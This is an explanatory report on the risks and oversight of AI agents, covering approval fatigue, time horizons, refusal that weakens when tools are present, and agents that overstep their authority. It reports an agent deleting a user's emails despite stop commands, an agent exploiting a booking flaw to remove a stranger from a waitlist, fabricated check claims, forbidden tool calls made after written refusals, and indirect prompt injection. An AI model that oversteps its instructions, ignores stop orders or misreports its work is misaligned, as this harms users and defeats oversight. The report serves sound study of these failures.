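About 80% of tool calls through the API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls), which have far more steps to check, than on the simplest ones (87%).

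These figures are based on Claude's judgements about fragments of larger tasks. Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They therefore treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, although some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The researchers also could not distinguish real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest clusters looked like security evaluations.

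Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to jobs with many steps. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and programmers can test and undo their work more easily than most people can. The data covers one company's models over a few months, so it gives little idea of how much freedom a depot or a hospital allows its agents. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a delivery agent that made 200 tool calls in an afternoon would take one or two irreversible actions.

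### Approval as oversight

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. According to a later Anthropic study, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is enough time to see many prompts.

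Careful and careless users could both produce the 93% acceptance rate, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. A user who refuses every harmful request, and 6% of the harmless ones for reasons of taste, would accept 93% overall. So would a user who notices none of the harmful requests and refuses 7% of the harmless ones. To tell these users apart, we would need to know how often people accept the harmful requests.

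But the figure shows that the prompts take a lot of attention for each action they stop. If the dispatcher has already approved sixty parcel moves in an afternoon, a request to cut short a driver's break will look much like the rest. The firm would probably get better oversight from five prompts about actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic responded to the problem by passing many of the approvals to a classifier, a second model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

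Anthropic also advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because such a rule would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the advice is reasonable. It would be better to require that someone can notice a problem and intervene in time, though regulators would find that harder to check than whether a system has an "approve" button.

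### Time horizons and running time

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares the length of turns with the time horizons published by METR, which evaluates AI models.

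METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent should complete with a given probability. METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form,

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

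where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta>0$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the probability is one half when $t=h$.

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

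A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would take to do it, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At the 50% horizon, an agent is expected to fail half the time, which few firms would accept for unsupervised work. Horizons for higher success rates are much shorter. If we set $\beta$ to 1 for illustration, a 50% horizon of five hours means an 80% horizon of 75 minutes and a 95% horizon of about 16 minutes. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

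The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

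Horizons also vary with the type of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Everyday work seems harder than the test tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with what OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

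All this weakens the comparison with turn lengths. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours when the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a five-hour task takes it an hour, and most of that gap disappears. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. The fall in interventions among its own staff is better evidence of an overhang, but those staff are software experts using their own company's product.

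### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They drew on research, product descriptions and news reports to examine how giving up control to agents affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, but they increase as agents become more autonomous. A mistake that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can produce a wrong tool call in an agent, which can lead to further errors.

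For security, Mitchell and colleagues see a sharper change at the top level. Developers who control which code an agent can call can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may open routes that nobody thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

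They consider the reply that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence, or that AI with general human-level abilities would be autonomous and could help with problems like climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

How much the ban covers depends on what counts as a constraint. The paper's table puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include the coding agents that people already use and interrupt every day. A ban only on code that escapes every limit is easier to defend but rules out much less. It would allow a coding agent in a sandbox, and the argument would then be about whether the sandbox can contain the agent's code.

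Their central claim, that risk rises with autonomy, is plausible for any given model because fewer checks leave more opportunities for harm, though they base it on an analysis of possible harms, not a count of incidents. Risk also depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A developer's own test cannot rule out rare failures, but a difference that large means an agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to its risk unless we also know which model it runs on.

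The missile example supports human control under fairly good conditions, since the people involved had a second source of information and a strong reason to check it. A dispatcher responding to the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon may have neither.

The alternative is to match the level to the job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but allows exceptions, such as agents in a closed simulation and work so complex that users would introduce errors by getting involved. The paper also proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, tools and environment. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it alone, then gradually add help from a user until it passed an agreed share of tasks.

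This test gives the same rating to an agent that needs help because its developers made it consult people and one that needs help because it is bad at the job. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that autonomy is separate from capability. A certificate would also need renewing whenever the developer changed the model or added a tool, which for many products would be often. Users can change the level themselves after certification. A user who turns on automatic approval, for example, has largely stopped being an approver.

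The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to adopt levels of autonomy, and even the level 5 agent has an emergency off-switch. The positions differ on whether an off-switch gives people enough control. It prevents damage only if someone is watching, recognises the problem and acts in time. If the dispatcher switches off the delivery agent at five o'clock, the agent will send no more parcels, but those it has already sent to the wrong town will still be there.

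## How risk changes when a model acts instead of answering

A plan from the chatbot could also have sent those parcels to the wrong town, but only after the dispatcher had read it, accepted it and moved the parcels. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), a catalogue of 67 agent systems, says that chatbots commonly cause harm through people who act on their output, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote. An agent can cause the harm itself, a property the paper calls "directness of impact".

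A person who carries out a model's plan may still follow bad advice, but has several chances to notice a mistake. For example, a dispatcher who moves eleven parcels by hand sees all eleven addresses. If an agent moves them once the dispatcher approves, the approval prompt may show only "Move 11 parcels to van 7?"

### From output to effect

A person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that the same error may be hard to reverse once an agent has acted on it in a bank account or a clinic. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not undo its outside effects. An engineer can reverse some of these separately, for example by resetting a test database, but cannot unsend a message.

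Even repeating an action can do damage. Suppose the delivery agent books an extra courier and the confirmation gets lost. Conventional software can safely retry by attaching the same identifying key to both requests, so the courier's system discards the duplicate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's model writes the request again from scratch, so the second version may differ and a key derived from the first may not match it. The paper cites a benchmark in which frontier models duplicated a change that was still in progress, or whose request arrived twice, in 56–74% of episodes. Putting a key on every change cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

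An error in a chat stays in the conversation until somebody uses it elsewhere, but an agent's error can spread to other systems through its tools. If an agent moves one parcel by mistake, that might change a driver's hours, trigger a message to a customer and alter an invoice. The dispatcher can move the parcel back, but the customer may already have gone out because of the message.

Agents can also act faster than people can check their work. A dispatcher who misreads a delivery rule may get a few parcels wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent can make the same mistake with every parcel in the depot within minutes.

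An agent reads a lot of text that strangers wrote, including web pages, emails and customers' delivery notes. This text goes into the same prompt as the firm's instructions, and current models do not reliably separate the two. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in the text, which is called indirect prompt injection. A chatbot that reads them may give a bad answer, but an agent may carry them out with the firm's permissions. In an older benchmark of 1,054 cases that Syed and colleagues cite, these attacks worked on a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 resists them better than the previous model did. Better models reduce the risk, but a delivery agent is still exposed to it because its job requires reading customers' notes.

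### Familiar faults in tool calls

Because agents run on language models, they inherit the models' false statements, biases and leaks of private data. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced 25 of them to a fabrication. In some, an agent stated a fact it had never looked up or claimed a check it had never performed. In others, it filled a tool's parameter with a placeholder, such as a file path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. Someone reading a chat answer would probably spot the placeholder, but in a tool call it may go unseen while later steps rely on the success message.

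Bias also becomes harder to see. If a chatbot describes one neighbourhood less favourably than another, the reader can see the sentence and object to it. A delivery agent with the same bias might give that neighbourhood later slots. Each slot would look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared several weeks of deliveries.

An agent can leak private data in the parameters of a tool call as well as in its reply. Syed and colleagues give the examples of an agent that includes personal details in a query to an outside search service, and one whose memory brings up a previous user's health data in a new session. Checking the final message would not catch the search query.

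### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed})=p^n.$$

At $p=0.99$, a task of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. The same reasoning applies to harmful acts. If each action has a probability $q$ of being harmful,

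$$P(\text{at least one harmful act})=1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each action independently has a probability $q=0.001$ of causing harm, the probability that at least one of 1,000 actions causes harm is about 63%. A delivery agent that makes 200 tool calls in an afternoon would reach 1,000 such actions in five afternoons, if every call could do harm.

The same calculation applies to a chatbot that gives 1,000 answers with the same rate of harmful ones, except that a reader can stop a harmful answer before it causes harm. If readers stopped nine in ten harmful answers, the chance of any harm would fall to about 10%.

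In the second formula, $n$ should count only the actions that could do harm, which may be far fewer than the steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions in 22 minutes while trying to get information from a colleague. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent, when it renamed a user account and sent a message to the wrong person.

### Errors that agents fix and errors they repeat

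Both formulas assume that a step is equally risky whatever happened before it. Without that assumption, the probability of getting through $n$ steps without a failure is

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the probability of failing at step $t$ after getting that far. Here a failure means that the run can no longer succeed, so an agent can make errors and still finish the job if it corrects them.

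Agents are fairly good at this when they get an error message, as when the dispatch system rejected the load for van 7. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered after explicit error messages, though not always efficiently. One model got 468 rejections for invalid building sites before it succeeded with seven. Without such messages, agents tended to lose track of details and leave out final steps.

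Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied such silent errors in six models working on long desktop tasks, most of which involved several applications. In one task, an agent skipped seven real billing records and made up charges at step 14. It put the invented charges in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

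The researchers collected 619 failed runs and identified the decisive mistake in each. Over four-fifths were mistakes of perception, planning or stopping at the wrong time, which gave no immediate warning on screen. These mistakes persisted for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. The researchers then restarted the agents at various points after the mistake. Without hints, GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of its own failed states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and no model recovered when restarted 25 steps after the mistake. These rates understate how often agents correct themselves, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent fixed its errors and completed the task. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start.

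Wang and colleagues' 95 runs have the same limitation, and a language model annotated them. Still, in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but reported the gyms as verified anyway.

An error can also make further errors more likely, because the model's next output depends on the text before it. When researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a task, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, accuracy on later steps fell. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. It estimates that similar behaviour occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks, though judging whether a single step was correct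 is partly subjective. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a related problem in which an error, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, gets into an agent's working files and later steps reuse it as if it were correct.

Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, while a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a probability $r$ of recovering. With $r=0$, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With $r=0.25$, about 60% do, although errors are just as likely to occur. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a firm could gain a lot from checks that reveal errors early, even without making the AI model more accurate.

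Dependence between actions also affects how harm is spread across runs. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a run of 1,000 actions contains one harmful act on average, whether or not the acts are independent. If they are independent, 63% of runs contain at least one. If instead one run in 50 starts with a misread instruction that leads to 50 harmful acts, and the other runs contain none, the average is still one per run, but a firm that tried the agent for ten runs would have an 82% chance of seeing no harmful acts.

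### Refusing in words while acting

The calculations so far concern mistakes, but people also ask models to do harmful things. Developers train models to refuse such requests, mostly by rating the text they write. In 2026, several groups tested whether models trained this way also refuse to make harmful tool calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly titled survey of legal definitions, tested six leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each model had simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as medicine and finance. Most of the harmful requests used a known manipulation technique, but two of the seven scenarios in each field were plain requests. Depending on the run, the standing instructions were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. In each of the 17,420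 runs, software checked separately whether the model attempted a forbidden call and whether its final text refused the request.

Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models. Much of this difference came from Claude making no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

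Even with the safety instructions, the model refused in its text but attempted the forbidden action in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful-request runs under those instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in its text, and Claude did so in 7%. Tools run before the model writes its final answer, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched data and then declined to reveal it. In a real system, it would still have sent the request for the data.

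Text and actions differed most clearly in runs where GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text but included the actual social security numbers or passwords in its tool calls. In another run, Claude identified the prompt as a manipulation attempt in its written reasoning, then argued that the tools had their own access controls and tried to read four production credentials. The tools did have access controls in that run, and these blocked the calls.

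Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for plain chat, one with tools and one with tools and extra pressure to comply. The five models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters, and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The main measure was

$$\text{divergence}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

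The models refused 44–76% of harmful requests in chat. With tools and no extra pressure, divergence ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low divergence is less reassuring than it looks. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions that stressed safety lowered divergence for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

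The prompts for the tool versions also mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the tools' availability. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by giving eight open-weight models the same harmful requests and moving from chat to tool use in stages.

| Model | Refusals in chat | With agent-style instructions, no tools | With tools visible, told to reply in words | With tools, told to act |
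|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

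Agent-style instructions alone made little consistent difference. Refusals fell when the tools were visible, even though the prompt asked for a reply in words, and fell further when the prompt asked for a tool call. The measurements are not strictly comparable, because another model judged the answers in the first two columns, while software checked for harmful tool calls in the other two.

### Why refusal weakens when tools are present

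*Mind the GAP* proposes that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes inside a model, and that safety training has mainly affected the first. This fits the mismatched runs, but Cartagena and Teixeira observed only behaviour, so they could not test it directly.

Gupta and colleagues looked inside their models for a refusal signal. For each model, they averaged the internal activations just before the first word of the response, separately for harmful and benign chat prompts, and took the direction from one average to the other:

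$$\hat r=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}\rVert},\qquad \text{refusal signal}=x\cdot\hat r,$$

where $x$ is the activation for the prompt being tested. With tools present, the signal was weaker in four of the five models. It also helped to predict unsafe calls. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model.

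Restoring the signal to its chat level, however, eliminated only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, which had few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of these cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. The signal is also a rough measure of refusal, since removing it made two of the models refuse more often in chat. It seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

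Rodríguez and colleagues found that their models' activations still distinguished harmful from benign requests when tools were present, but a request needed a stronger harm signal to trigger a refusal than in chat. This suggests that the models detect the harm, but that detecting it is less likely to lead to a refusal.

Tool use can also weaken refusals in text, so separate processes for text and tools cannot be the whole explanation. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on harmful questions about pictures. The models answered with and without ordinary tools, such as zooming in or reading text, and the researchers scored only the answers. Every model failed to refuse more of the harmful requests when it had tools, with an average increase of 5.7 percentage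 points. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture had almost the same effect as a real one, so the content of the tool results was probably not the main cause.

One proposed explanation is context dilution, in which tool results pile up between the harmful request and the answer. Failures rose with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is going to refuse would probably make fewer calls anyway. In a better test, repeating the original request and picture just before the answer reduced failures in all the models tested.

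### Evidence that refusal can carry over

Fairly simple changes close some of the gap. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, running as plain tool-calling agents, never refused the harmful tasks in a standard test. When given a safety-reasoning step and a tool for refusing, they refused over 90% of those tasks without further training. The models apparently already had the ability to refuse, but the original harness had not brought it out.

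Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training on text alone would affect tool calls. They gave seven open-weight models one tool, which fetched a web page. Before the training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, much like the mismatches in *Mind the GAP*. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, with no tool calls in the training data.

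Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes-3's by 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 19.6. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of benign requests. Of the other four models, one also became less likely to make benign calls, two stopped making them and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The results show that refusal training can transfer, but not how reliably, because each model was trained only once.

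A model that does not call a tool has not necessarily refused the request. In the same study, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from what it had learned in training. When those answers are counted, 67.2% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful.

Developers have also begun to test agent misuse separately from harmful chat requests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests to its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refuses legitimate ones more often.

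### From the tests to deployed products

None of these experiments measures how often deployed agents cause harm. Most of the requests were harmful by design, so the 52% divergence is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The tools in *Mind the GAP* returned all their data without checking who was asking, whereas a hospital's database would normally check the user's authorisation. Gupta and colleagues never executed the tool calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, they detected no change in how often the models attempted them, but private data appeared in fewer answers.

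Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website than with no standing instructions, and it reported a similar improvement for Claude Mythos 5.1. A company that builds an agent through the API writes its own instructions, so it cannot assume it will get the same results.

Products could also do worse than the tests suggest. Gupta and colleagues scored a single response, while a working agent may run for hours, with more tool results between the original request and each new action. Scoring calls one at a time misses harmful combinations. *Mind the GAP* gives the example of a model that retrieves a patient list and queries a medication database in two permitted calls, then combines the results into information it should not disclose.

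Outsiders have had little public information about the safety of AI agents. Of the 67 agent systems that Casper and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2024, 13 had a published safety policy and six had public results from external safety testing.

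## Agents acting outside what they were asked to do

The refusal tests used deliberately harmful requests. Most people don't ask agents for anything like that, but an agent can still take a step its user didn't want while working toward the result they asked for.

The delivery firm's instruction, "by six, without overtime", does not cover leaving parcels with neighbours, hiring an outside courier or cancelling a collection to free a van. The dispatcher might welcome the first, want to hear about the second and be furious about the third, but people don't write down all these preferences when giving an instruction at ten past one.

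### How an agent fills in the limits of a task

An agent's authorisation scope is what the person or organisation it acts for has allowed it to do. Conventional software sets such limits with access controls, which give each user a fixed list of permitted operations, but an agent gets much of its authority from instructions in ordinary language. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a person who delegates a task in a sentence also gives the agent considerable discretion. The agent interprets the request, plans the work, decides what to do along the way and chooses how to report it.

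A new human dispatcher would handle the same vague request mostly by knowing how delivery firms work and asking a colleague about the rest. An agent has to infer the limits from its prompt, its training and whatever it finds while working.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth, ".env.old", looks like junk from its name but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the two junk files and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding products in the example also deleted the credentials, and a test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have passed them.

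Qu and colleagues call such actions "overeager". If $A$ is the set of actions that the user has authorised, explicitly or implicitly, then an action $a$ is overeager when

$$a\notin A\quad\text{and}\quad(a\text{ changes something, or reads something sensitive}).$$

The only difficulty is determining $A$, because the user never writes most of it down. To measure how much writing it down helps, the researchers ran 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one task in each pair included a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of the tasks with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%.

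Those tasks were hand-picked, and the effect was much smaller in a broader set where the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features. For GLM-4.6, the difference fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the limits seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the task. Users can also state only the limits they think of, and a user who remembered what was in ".env.old" would probably have mentioned it.

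### An instruction that got lost

Even an explicit limit works only if the agent still has that instruction when it acts. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In February 2026 the agent began deleting Yue's email. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident.

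Yue noticed that the agent was running commands to clear out old mail and asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue told it to stop three times, but it carried on. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

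Yue attributed the failure to compaction. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue said the real inbox was so large that the harness summarised the conversation and left out the instruction to wait. This does not explain why the later messages failed to stop the agent. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent afterwards admitted violating the instruction and promised not to do so again. The model wrote this after Yue had told it what it had done, so the admission is weak evidence about the cause. The promise will do little to prevent a repeat unless the harness includes it in later prompts.

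### Able, permitted and harmful

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked the AI agent OpenClaw to book his gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agent found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. Axios says Andrew then asked the agent to move him up a waitlist, while the Australian Computer Society reports that he asked whether it could. The agent removed a stranger from the list and told Andrew that it had "tested" this on the person in first place.

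The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it, so the agent was able to remove the stranger even though this was not permitted. The ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency classed the removal as specification gaming, achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. Axios sees the same pattern in much larger incidents during AI companies' own evaluations, where people also set the objective and agents improvised the means.

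If the gym's rules give nobody a legitimate way to skip the waitlist, the correct answer to Andrew's question was no. An agent that keeps looking for a way to say yes will eventually consider displacing other people on the list.

The unauthorised act in this case did harm, because the stranger lost a place, but an unauthorised act can also be harmless. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages, all of them promotions. Emily has lost nothing she wanted, but the agent has gone beyond her request. An agent can also cause harm while acting within its authority. If the dispatcher tells the delivery agent to send a parcel to an address that turns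 out to be wrong, the parcel goes astray even though the agent did what it was asked.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the case of Emily's promotions matters because an agent that exceeds its authority has failed in its basic duty, whatever the result. They draw on the law of agency, which defines an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control. The case also matters in practice, because Emily was lucky that the agent's judgement matched hers this time, and she found out only because she checked.

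Users seem to mind when an agent acts without checking with them first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They expressed what the researchers call delegation regret when the agent acted without showing them the action first, even if they rated the result as successful. Drafting and sending an email to a professor got the lowest trust (3.10 out of 5) and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first (4.65). Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes, but the students' trust did not fall in the same way.

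The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. This explanation fits the results, but only one of the five tasks involved sending anything to another person, and students may simply be nervous about writing to professors.

### How AuthorizationBench works

Most safety tests score an agent by the harm it causes, so they would pass the agent in Emily's story. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to score overstepping separately. Each task has an "authorisation contract":

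$$\mathcal{A}=(I,\mathcal{C},\mathcal{O})$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of criteria for completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside what the user authorised. The agent sees the instruction but not the other two lists. It completes the task if it meets any criterion in $\mathcal{C}$, and it oversteps if it takes any action in $\mathcal{O}$, so a single run can do both. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix, but it also posted a reply from the user's account that contained sensitive code.

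The researchers started from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, drawn from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each into a working task with simulated services, such as an email account or a shop. They made 242 more tasks by changing one feature at a time, either the setting, the harm overstepping would do, or the pressure on the agent to overstep. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

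Most of the pressures on an agent to take a forbidden action are ordinary. For example, the instruction may be vague, or an expired instruction may remain in the agent's memory. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Someone without authority may describe the forbidden action as reasonable. The two malicious kinds are a planted command to take the action and a forged document that appears to authorise it.

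Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the runs. In a sample of 100, its judgments matched a human annotator's in every run on whether the task was completed and in 97 on whether the agent overstepped.

### What the agents did

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Both models ran in the same harness at high reasoning effort, so the harness cannot explain the gap. The last two columns of the table cover only 87 matched pairs of tasks, each with one version that used an ordinary pressure and one that used a malicious pressure.

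| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort | Ordinary pressure | Malicious pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

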